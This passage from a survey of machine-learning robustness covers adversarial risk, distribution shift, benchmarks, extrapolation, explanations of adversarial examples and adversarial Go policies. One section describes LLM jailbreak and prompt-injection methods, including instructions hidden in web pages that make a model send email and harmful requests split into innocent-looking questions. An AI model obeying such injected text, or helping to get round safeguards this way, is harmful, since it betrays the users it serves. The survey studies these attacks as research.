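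The choice between the prediction-change and error-region definitions can greatly affect how robust a program appears. Diochnos and colleagues show this for rules that answer "yes" if certain boxes on a form are all ticked. Suppose the correct rule requires the first 5 of 20 boxes, and a program has learned to require all 20. On forms ticked at random, the program is wrong only about 3% of the time. To change its answer, an attacker usually has to tick all the empty boxes, about ten. To make its answer wrong, the attacker only has to finish ticking the first five, about 2.5 changes on average. The program therefore looks about four times as robust under the prediction-change definition as under the error-region one.

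Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition, partly because it gives a perfect classifier zero adversarial risk, while the other two definitions can give it a high risk. But the error-region definition requires the true label of every altered input, and usually nobody has labeled those inputs. Researchers who use the original input's label instead assume that the perturbation set is small enough that the true label stays the same.

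### Ignoring a change that matters

Classifier B keeps its answer when it should change it, which is the opposite of how classifiers fail under most evasion attacks. Tramèr and colleagues, building on work by Jacobsen and colleagues, call an input that causes this failure an invariance adversarial example. They tested whether defences against ordinary adversarial examples make the failure more common.

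Their experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each image, an automated attack found the nearest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and then made the original look more like it, within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled samples of the altered images. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, the automated attack succeeded on 37% of images and the alterations made by hand succeeded on 88%.

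One of the classifiers they tested was mathematically proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any alteration within that limit. On the 100 automated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's on only 63%. On the hand-made examples, they matched on 12%. The proof was correct, but if the perturbation set around a 3 includes an 8, a classifier proven to output "3" for the whole set will mislabel the 8.

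Undefended networks did better at this task. In a separate test, the attack changed only a small number of pixels. An undefended network agreed with people on 80% of the images they gave a new label, while five defended networks agreed on between 27% and 58%.

An ε of 0.4 is large, but reducing it to fix this problem would allow the classifier to make mistakes on larger changes that don't matter, such as a shift in brightness. Tramèr and colleagues show two alterations of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch that have the same ℓ2 norm. One adds random noise that leaves the bird plainly visible, and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple, so no single limit on that norm can permit the first and exclude the second. They also prove that building a distance measure that always matches the true labels is as hard as the classification task itself, since one could then classify any input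 by finding the nearest labelled example.

MNIST was the only image dataset on which models were robust enough for such a test, so the evidence for photographs is examples rather than measured rates. On MNIST, training with rotated and shifted images reduced the problem, but models also trained against large alterations still did worse than an undefended model.

### Attacks as changes of distribution

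Adversarial risk concerns changes to single inputs, while general robustness often concerns changes to a whole distribution. A mathematical result connects them. Let P be the original distribution, and consider every distribution Q that someone could produce by moving each input in P by at most ε and keeping its label. Mathematicians say that such a Q lies within ε of P in the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Then

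E over P of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ] = max over Q of { E over Q of [ loss(f(x), y) ] }

The left side is the average of the worst loss for each input, and the right side is the worst average loss over nearby distributions. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the left side is adversarial risk.

A small example shows why the adversarial risk on P equals the highest error rate on any permitted Q. Suppose P consists of three photographs. The classifier misreads each of the first two under some permitted alteration and never misreads the third, so its adversarial risk is 2/3. Replacing the first two with their misread versions and leaving the third alone gives a Q with an error rate of 2/3. No other permitted Q can have a higher error rate, because no permitted alteration makes the classifier misread the third photograph.

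*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a review, credits Gao and colleagues with finding the result for discrete distributions in 2017 and later extending it. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves a version for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, including the loss that counts errors. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states it for classifiers with labelled data.

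With this result, adversarial robustness fits Freiesleben and Grote's scheme. The target is accuracy, the modifier is the source of the inputs, and the domain is the set of distributions within ε of the original. A claim about robustness to fog has the same target and modifier but a different domain. The road-sign classifier loses 7 points of accuracy when the domain is clear weather and fog, and 82 points when the domain is the set of distributions that the permitted alterations can produce.

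Sometimes a result for one domain also puts a limit on errors in another. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) derives a bound for new distributions:

error on the new distribution ≤ adversarial risk within distance R + μ/R

Here μ is the average distance that inputs must move to turn the old distribution into the new one, so at most a share μ/R of inputs can have moved further than R. In the worst case the model gets all of those wrong, and the rest add at most the adversarial risk to the error. Suppose adversarial risk is 20% at R = 0.1 and inputs move by 0.01 on average. Then at most 10% have moved further than 0.1, and the error can't exceed 30%. The bound exceeds 100% when μ is larger than R, so it is probably useless for fog, which alters most pixels in every photograph.

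### An adversary who adapts

The equation holds for a fixed model, and the worst distribution depends on that model's weak points, whereas fog doesn't. If the developers retrain the classifier on foggy photographs, next winter's fog will be much like last winter's, but an attacker can examine the new classifier and look for new weak points.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe this as a question of who moves first. If the attacker's method does not depend on the defender's model, it produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples and train on them, or train a detector to recognise them. If the method depends on the model, there is no fixed distribution to learn. Several research groups proposed detectors that identified adversarial examples by their statistics, and Carlini and Wagner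 then broke many of these detectors.

Adversarial risk accounts for an adaptive attacker only within the perturbation set, where the maximum already includes every alteration. A low adversarial risk therefore gives no protection against an attacker who crops the image or puts a sticker on the sign when small pixel changes no longer work. The measure can also exaggerate the danger. Diochnos and colleagues point out that their definitions count any alteration that exists, even if finding it would take more computing power than anyone has. A high adversarial risk may therefore not matter against an attacker who knows little about the model.

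### Adversarial training and certification

Adversarial training replaces the average loss that ordinary training minimises with the average worst-case loss:

minimise (1/n) Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

At each step the algorithm takes some training images and searches for alterations that raise the loss, usually by following its slope in several small moves. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. The method often works, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, because the search can miss the worst alteration. The result also depends heavily on the chosen limit. Tramèr and colleagues cite Madry and colleagues' finding that a digit classifier trained against alterations of up to 0.3 had very little robustness at 0.4.

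Certification proves that, for a given model and input, no alteration in the perturbation set changes the answer, so even a better attack cannot find one that does. The proof doesn't cover larger or different alterations, and it doesn't establish that the answer is still correct if an alteration can change the true label. A figure such as 87% also describes only the test images, so applying it to new ones requires the same i.i.d. assumption as any other test score.

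Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose an attack finds damaging alterations for 600 of 1,000 photographs, and a certification method proves that 300 others are safe. Robust accuracy on these photographs is then between 30% and 40%, because the remaining 100 might be safe or a better attack might break them. The developers of the road-sign classifier could try every alteration on their list, so its 15% is exact for those photographs. There are too many possible pixel changes to try them all, and Croce and colleagues note that finding the exact figure is computationally intractable in general.

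### RobustBench

Researchers have often overestimated their defences by testing them with weak attacks. Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard, to test image classifiers by a common standard. The attacker knows the whole model and can alter each image only up to a fixed limit. The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break. One of the four uses only the model's outputs. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the leaderboard also shows a lower figure if anyone finds a stronger attack.

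*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. The table gives the most robust model in each category. The last column shows how much less accurate robust models are on unaltered images, on average, than ordinary models with the same architecture.

| Images and limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Average cost in ordinary accuracy |
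|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

Progress has been slow. The leading model for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit in March 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, according to Croce and colleagues, and the record has since risen by less than 9 points. The leading model still misclassifies about a quarter of these small images when each pixel value may change by at most 8 steps. The accuracy losses in the last column are less certain, because Bunzel took the accuracies of ordinary models from earlier publications and model collections instead of testing them again, and because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models under the ℓ∞ limit had been trained on extra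 data.

RobustBench's adversarial leaderboard has no category for stickers, cropping or rotation. It also excludes models that choose their answers partly at random, or that make the slope of the loss useless to an attacker, because these features often stop the standard attacks without making a model much more robust. RobustBench ranks models separately on common corruptions such as fog, using average accuracy because no attacker chooses the corruption.

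### Do real attackers keep to small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues object that most papers on defences study "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Their complaint is with papers that claim to improve security by defending against small changes to a random input. A real attacker, they argue, may have much more freedom. They distinguish five cases:

- Indistinguishable perturbation. The attacker receives an input and may alter it only in ways that nobody could notice.
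- Content-preserving perturbation. The attacker receives an input and may alter it visibly, provided it keeps its content.
- Non-suspicious input. The attacker may submit anything that looks genuine to a person.
- Content-constrained input. The attacker may submit anything with a certain content or function, such as a program that still does its damage.
- Unconstrained input. The attacker may submit anything at all.

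Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match may want to evade an automatic copyright filter. The viewers are on the attacker's side and will accept a cropped picture or a large border, so the changes needn't be small. Gilmer and colleagues say that such attacks already happen, and the altered phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues report fit the same pattern. Real examples of attacks that only have to avoid suspicion are harder to find. A hidden command in a television advertisement might make a voice assistant unlock a door, but the scenario requires someone to be listening and the device not to confirm the command aloud.

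Croce and colleagues accept that robustness to small changes isn't sufficient, but call it necessary. This is correct if the attacker can make such changes. Someone who uploads an image file controls every pixel and can defeat a filter that fails on tiny alterations, but someone who can only put a sticker on a road sign doesn't have that control. Even where this robustness is necessary, achieving it may not reduce the harm. For example, a copyright filter that withstands every change of up to 8 steps per pixel value is no better protected against cropping.

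Another reply is that security isn't the only reason to study small changes. Models now come close to human performance on many standard image tests, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats adversarial robustness as a separate measure of progress in machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues exempt research with motives other than security from their criticism. They object to papers that present a higher score on small changes as protection for a real product without naming an attacker who is limited to such changes.

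### Language models have no agreed perturbation set

A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a language model's safeguards, for example to obtain instructions for building explosives. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on such attacks lacks the clearly defined problem that image researchers had.

With images, the limit on changes comes from the task. If someone replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog and the model answers "dog", nothing has gone wrong, so the attacker has to stay close to the original. With jailbreaks, the developer wants the model never to give certain answers, whatever the prompt. There is no original to stay close to, and researchers almost always allow any text. If one removes the original input and the size limit from the formula for adversarial risk, what remains is

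max over all prompts p of 1{the answer to p is harmful}

This measure can only be 0 or 1. It can't rank a model with one successful jailbreak against a model with thousands, because both score 1.

Researchers could agree on a smaller set of prompts, but deciding what belongs in it is hard. A request to repeat a harmful text may produce harmful output without revealing any new weakness. Attackers also use role play, extremely long prompts, strings of gibberish, or conversations that approach the subject gradually. Some studies even let the attacker retrain the model, which would make attacking an image classifier trivial because the attacker could train it to be inaccurate.

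It is also unclear what counts as a successful attack. Anyone can check whether a classifier answered "dog", but there is no formal definition of a harmful answer. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, and some of these judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still miss the harmful answers that the judge misses.

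Prompt injection is a partial exception. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a language model will read while working for a user. The target is often clear because the attacker has a specific goal, such as making the model send an email, and a tester can check whether it did. But the domain remains open because the hidden text can take almost any form.

One reply that Rando and colleagues discuss is that researchers could study limited problems, such as jailbreaks with a prefix of fixed length. Researchers have mostly preferred unrestricted attackers because they are more realistic. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for more realism, but here it has made results harder to compare. Another reply is that preventing one kind of output altogether should be easier than classifying every image correctly. However, an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that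 each look innocent.

Another reply is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true in average cases, but they maintain in the version of their paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference that worst-case security has barely improved. Their claim is difficult to check because people still find stronger jailbreaks than automated searches do. A low success rate on known prompts may only mean that nobody has yet tried a more effective one.

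## Generalisation near and beyond the edge of the training data

Fog, stickers and small pixel changes all produce inputs unlike the ones a model learned from. Statisticians call prediction between known examples interpolation and prediction beyond them extrapolation. Suppose an engineer measures a car's braking distance at speeds from 30 to 70 km/h and fits a curve. Using the curve to predict the distance at 50 km/h is interpolation, and using it at 100 km/h is extrapolation. Extrapolation is riskier here because many curves that match between 30 and 70 km/h differ at 100 km/h.

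With one variable, such as speed, the edges of the data are the lowest and highest values measured. A photograph has thousands of variables, and researchers disagree about where the edge of a collection of photographs lies.

### The convex hull

The usual formal definition of interpolation and extrapolation uses the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a prediction as interpolation if the new input is inside or on the hull, and as extrapolation otherwise. They argue that interpolation almost never happens above about 100 dimensions.

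A new image lies inside the convex hull of the training images only if it is within their range in every direction at once. Suppose there are 1,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, as in CIFAR-10, and the values vary independently. A new image has a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside the training range on any one pixel value, but its chance of staying within the range on all of them is (999/1001)³⁰⁷², or about 0.2%. The hull is smaller than the box formed by these ranges, so even fewer images fall inside it. Pixels in real photographs aren't independent, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

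Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the convex hull of the training points if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and almost certainly outside if there are fewer. The threshold is about 50 points for d = 20 and about 11 trillion for d = 100.

They also tested real images. In one experiment, a network trained on ImageNet represented each image as 512 numbers, and the researchers kept 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull of the training images.

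| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

An image that lies outside the hull on 30 of the numbers also lies outside it on all 512, because adding numbers can't bring it back inside. Yet classifiers do well on such test images. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models extrapolate all the time, and that being inside or outside the hull is a poor predictor of how well a model will perform. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that, by this definition, data that vary in many independent ways require extrapolation even when training and test data share a distribution.

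### Is the hull the right edge?

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but thinks it describes the wrong space. In a simplified version of his example, photographs of a sign differ only in camera angle θ, and a network encodes the angle as (cos θ, sin θ). Training photographs at 0° and 90° become the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their hull is the straight line between them. A new photograph at 45° becomes (0.71, 0.71), which is off that line even though its angle is halfway between those of the training photographs.

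Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this reply by showing that even data on a one-dimensional curve need an exponentially large training set if the curve winds through many dimensions. The two sides therefore agree about what happens in the large space but disagree about whether to explain a model's success there or in a smaller one.

To find the smaller space, Bonnasse-Gahot trained modest networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took the 128 numbers each network computed just before its final answer. He then reduced these to between 2 and 16 numbers with an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. Four or eight numbers were usually enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and with that many, nearly all test images lay inside the hull.

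However, compression can be misleading. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular methods for plotting data in two dimensions to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but many appeared to in the plots. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that his compression kept the information needed for classification, but doesn't show that it preserved the hull. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* also reports test images well outside the hull in an uncompressed 64-dimensional layer of a trained network.

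Bonnasse-Gahot also tested whether being inside the hull predicted a correct answer, which matters more for robustness. He could do this with images compressed to 16 numbers, because about half the test images then fell inside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image was a much better predictor. The classifier was more likely to misread an image inside the hull but far from any training image, and was usually right about an image just outside the hull but close to a training image. Some distance measures gave a different pattern for one weak type of network on CIFAR-10. Engineers who use the hull to decide when to trust a fitted model have had the same difficulty, and *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses a proposal to enlarge the hull because it may be too conservative.

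### Manifolds and dense regions

The edge could also be defined by the data manifold. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and photographs of road signs vary in relatively few ways, such as angle, distance and light. The manifold is the thin, curved surface that these variations form in the space of all possible images. This definition fits the intuition that the 45° photograph lies between the other two, but nobody has an equation for the manifold of real photographs. Freiesleben and Grote define extrapolation by the manifold and suggest that the convex hull is too narrow a version of it, but they concede that how the training data span the manifold is controversial.

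Another approach looks at where the training data are dense. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) counts any point outside the support of the training distribution, roughly the region in which it can produce inputs, as extrapolation. It adds that estimation is also difficult in sparse regions inside the support. If only three of a classifier's million training photographs show snow, snow is in the support but the classifier has learned little about it. On this view the edge is gradual and moves outward as developers collect more data. This approach still requires a measure of distance. Pixel distance is a poor one, because a noisy copy of a goldfinch photograph can be as far from the original as a photograph of a pineapple.

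How impressive a result looks depends on where the edge of the training data is drawn. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, does well on sketches and other images that older classifiers found difficult. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, divided a huge collection of web images into natural images, sketches and ambiguous cases to test whether CLIP generalises from one kind to another. It concludes that much of CLIP's apparent generalisation comes from examples of the supposedly new kind in its training data.

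Predictions beyond the edge of the training data, however one draws it, need assumptions that the data can't supply. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* describes a method by Pfister and Bühlmann that bounds the values a curve can take outside the data, provided it bends no more sharply there than inside. *Into the danger zone* (2026) fits functions on a cube and tests them on boxes of other sizes. The error shrinks as training data increase, at a rate that depends on where the test inputs lie.

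*Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* finds that neural networks' predictions tend towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a sign classifier, that guess would give each sign a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. Such a prediction is safer than a confident error if the car slows down in response, but it still doesn't identify the sign.

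### Extrapolation as one kind of robustness

Freiesleben and Grote argue against reducing robustness to extrapolation, although both concern inputs that may lie outside the training data. Extrapolation assumes that the prediction task stays the same, so the relation between inputs and labels, P(Y | X), must not change, whereas robustness allows that relation to change too.

Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it. In a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, 47% of those with the shadow have it. In a screening programme where only 1% have the disease, the figure is about 7%. The X-rays in the screening programme look just like the hospital's, so the model isn't extrapolating, but the probability it should assign to the same image has changed. A model that keeps outputting 47% isn't robust to the move from the hospital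 to the screening programme.

Freiesleben and Grote conclude that extrapolation is at most a sub-type of robustness. The qualification "at most" is needed because they accept that extrapolation can occur without a distribution shift, when new data come from the training distribution but the training set happens not to cover them. Under the hull definition, nearly every ordinary test image is a case of extrapolation, and the overlap with robustness becomes largely accidental.

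### Xu and Mannor's theorem

*Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) connects robustness to generalisation in a different way, by dividing all possible labelled examples into K cells, chosen independently of the training data. A learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if, whenever a new example falls into the same cell as a training example, the trained model's losses on the two differ by at most ε. A cell might contain, for example, nearly identical photographs of stop signs. If ε is small enough, a model that reads the training photograph correctly must read the others correctly too.

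If the n training examples are i.i.d. and no loss exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε + M √[(2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n]

With 100 cells, 10,000 training examples, M = 1 and ε = 0, the two losses differ by at most 0.12 with 95% confidence. With 10,000 cells, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. This seriously limits the bound's use for images, because splitting each of 3,072 pixel values into "dark" and "light" produces 2³⁰⁷² cells.

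The condition restricts the model only in cells that contain a training example, so the loss in an empty cell can be anything up to M. The bound still holds because new examples from the same distribution rarely fall in empty cells, provided there are enough training examples for the number of cells. If half the inputs in deployment fall in those cells, for example in winter, the theorem does not limit the errors there. Xu and Mannor only conjecture that a similar bound holds when the training and deployment distributions differ slightly.

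Their best-known result is that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is weakly robust. Weak robustness drops the comparison of neighbouring examples. It requires that, as the training set grows, the model's average loss on almost every equally large test set from the same distribution exceed its average training loss by at most an amount that shrinks to zero. This nearly restates the definition of generalisation, so the equivalence is less surprising than it sounds. An algorithm can be weakly robust even if its models have an adversarial example next to every photograph, as long as ordinary sampling almost never produces one. The theorem therefore doesn't show that models that generalise resist attack.

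### Where are the adversarial examples?

A model can generalise well and still fail on inputs very close to ordinary ones. Four prominent explanations for these failures differ on where adversarial examples lie relative to the training data.

| Explanation | Where adversarial examples lie | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the manifold | Just off the surface of natural images | Detecting such inputs or moving them back |
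| Ordinary errors close by | In the same regions as the model's other errors | Lower error rates, including in noise |
| Predictive features people don't use | Wherever a small change alters those features | Keeping the model from relying on them |
| Too little data | In regions the training set doesn't settle | More data |

The explanations aren't mutually exclusive. For instance, a model might rely on a fragile feature because it had too little data to learn a better one.

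### Off the manifold or on it

If natural images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, training teaches a model nothing about what lies just off it. An attacker who can change every pixel can move an image off the manifold in a direction in which photographs never vary. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this idea partly on synthetic images of letters, where they knew the manifold because they controlled how the images were generated. For other image collections, they approximated the manifold with a generative model.

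Ordinary adversarial examples did leave the manifold, but altering the settings from which the generator produced an image could also create adversarial examples that stayed on it. These amounted to unusual but genuine images that the classifier got wrong. As the training set grew, these errors became rarer along with ordinary test errors, and the paper concludes that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation. Robustness to unrestricted changes didn't improve in the same way.

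Defences built on the off-manifold idea have a poor record. PixelDefend used a generative model to move suspicious images back towards natural ones before classifying them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%. This shows that moving images back to the manifold is hard, but it doesn't refute the off-manifold explanation, because the generative model only approximates the manifold and has weak points of its own.

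### Errors close by in high dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*, used synthetic data so that the manifold was known exactly. The data lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network had to tell which sphere a point was on. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

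These adversarial examples can't be due to leaving the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues explain them by a fact about spheres: in high dimensions, almost all of the surface lies near any equator one chooses. A cap that covers just 1% of the surface therefore reaches nearly to the equator, and most points are close to it. If a model errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

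Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With n = 500, this expression is 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and only 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. Making the model 100,000 times more accurate barely more than doubles the distance.

The bound doesn't apply to a model with no errors, and such models exist for this task. A network with a design suited to spheres learned a perfect solution from 50 million points. When the researchers trained it on only one million, it again made no errors on 20 million random test points. However, more than 300 of its 500 internal coefficients were outside the range required for perfect classification, and adversarial examples reappeared. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) later described another method that classifies the spheres almost perfectly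 even under attack.

It is less clear that the sphere bound applies to photographs. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves similar results for other distributions, but only for classes that take up enough of the space. Real images may be concentrated in a much smaller region, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry rather than a proof that robust image classification is impossible. On MNIST, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues constructed a set of errors covering 1% of images at an average distance of 6.59, whereas an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The network's errors were much closer than its error rate required, so geometry alone doesn't explain them on MNIST.

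### What errors in noise imply

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect the distance to the nearest error with something easier to measure, the error rate under random noise. Suppose a classifier reads a photograph correctly, but misreads it in 1% of cases when someone adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation 0.1. It crosses the boundary 1% of the time, so the boundary must be at a distance of

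−σ Φ⁻¹(0.01) = 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23

The noise as a whole is much longer than this. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so typical noise has length 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39. The nearest error, at a distance of 0.23, is about 170 times closer to the photograph than a typical noisy copy is. An alteration of that length, spread evenly over the image, would change each value by about a sixth of a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In Ford and colleagues' example of 32 × 32 images, the noise has length 5.54 and the nearest error is about 24 times closer.

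The calculation assumes that

- the boundary is flat at the scale of the noise;
- the noise doesn't change the true label;
- the noise is normal, independent and equally strong for every pixel value, which ignores the cut-off at pure black and pure white;
- distance is measured by the ℓ2 norm.

Flatness is the doubtful assumption, since the boundary of a neural network is curved. Ford and colleagues tested it on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, used it to predict the distance to the nearest error, and compared that with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. Most images were close to the prediction, but individual images could differ widely from it. For a photograph of a panda, the calculation predicted one particular kind of error at a distance of 0.246 and the attack found one at 0.189,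 but another attack, which could produce any wrong answer, succeeded at 0.024.

A related theorem holds whatever the shape of the boundary. If a classifier errs on a share μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This bound applies to noisy copies and not necessarily to the clean photograph. A network could in principle classify images close to each clean image correctly but make errors further out. Ford and colleagues found something like this in an adversarially trained MNIST network, which withstood small alterations but did no better on noisy images.

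For typical image classifiers of that period, nearby errors were about as close as the classifiers' performance in noise would suggest. An attack finds these errors because it searches in the direction that leads to them, while nearly all the length of a random noise vector lies in other directions. Whether training against noise also protects against attack, or the reverse, is a separate question.

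### Features that people don't use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that models are vulnerable because they learn patterns in images that really do predict the label but that people don't notice. A small alteration to an image can reverse some of these patterns, but a classifier trained only for accuracy will still use them because they help it predict the label.

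In their main experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network took it for a different class, then labelled it with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled throughout, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy. When each class was always replaced by the next one on the list, it reached 43.7%, although a network that had learned from the visible content would have been wrong every time. Guessing would give 10%. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the right label on unaltered images.

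Later work has narrowed this conclusion. In a 2019 comment, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others. Training a new network on them in the same way taught it nothing useful about real images, so only some adversarial examples exploit predictive features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that these features lose most of their usefulness when a model learns by other methods, such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image. They may be predictive for a network trained to classify without being generally informative about the image.

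### Too little data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 50 percentage points more accurate under attack on its training images than on new ones. The paper then studies an artificial problem in which two classes scatter around opposite centres in d dimensions. In some versions, a single labelled example is enough to classify new points accurately, but the number needed to classify them under attack grows roughly with √d, whatever the learning algorithm. In another version, where the values cluster around two extremes as the pixels of MNIST do, rounding each value removes the need for extra data.

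Ford and colleagues found a similar gap without an attacker. A network trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images reached 99.9% accuracy on those noisy training images and 77.5% on new images with the same noise.

More data has helped in practice, though there may be a ceiling. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and raised robust accuracy by more than 5 points over the previous best. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, much of it artificially generated. Their best network reached 74% robust accuracy, and they project that larger networks and more data would level off near 90%. From a small test, they estimated that people would also level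 off at about 90%, because some of the attacks had changed what the picture showed. The remaining errors would then be partly due to allowed perturbations that change the correct label.

### Go programs and unusual positions

An attacker can reach inputs that training seldom covers without using tiny alterations. KataGo, a freely available program that plays the board game Go, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

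The attacking program won by using a trap rather than by playing Go well. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Strong players rarely produce such positions, so KataGo's self-play training had included few of them. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and used it to beat KataGo and other leading programs without a computer's help during the game.

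The Go case is unusually clear. The rules don't change, so a position has the same correct evaluation in training and under attack, and the failure can't be blamed on an ambiguous label. The attacker may also play any legal move, so there is no limit on the size of a change. KataGo's record in ordinary games was excellent evidence of how it would play in other ordinary games, but it gave no indication that KataGo was vulnerable to the ring.

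*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, each against newly trained attackers. In the first, KataGo's developers had added hand-made examples of the ring positions to its training, and an attacker still won 91% of games. In the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it for nine rounds, after which a new attacker won 81%. The third was a program they built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and an attacker won 78%.

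Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. This suggests that the defended programs had learned to handle particular positions but not surrounded rings in general.

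## Whether natural and adversarial robustness come together

If natural and adversarial robustness were one property, making a model better at resisting attacks should also make it better at reading signs in fog, and vice versa. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey that summarises 380 papers, treats the two as separate branches of robustness. This describes how researchers divide their work, but the two could still improve or worsen together in actual models. Researchers usually test this by training a model for one kind of robustness and measuring the other.

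### Training for one and testing the other

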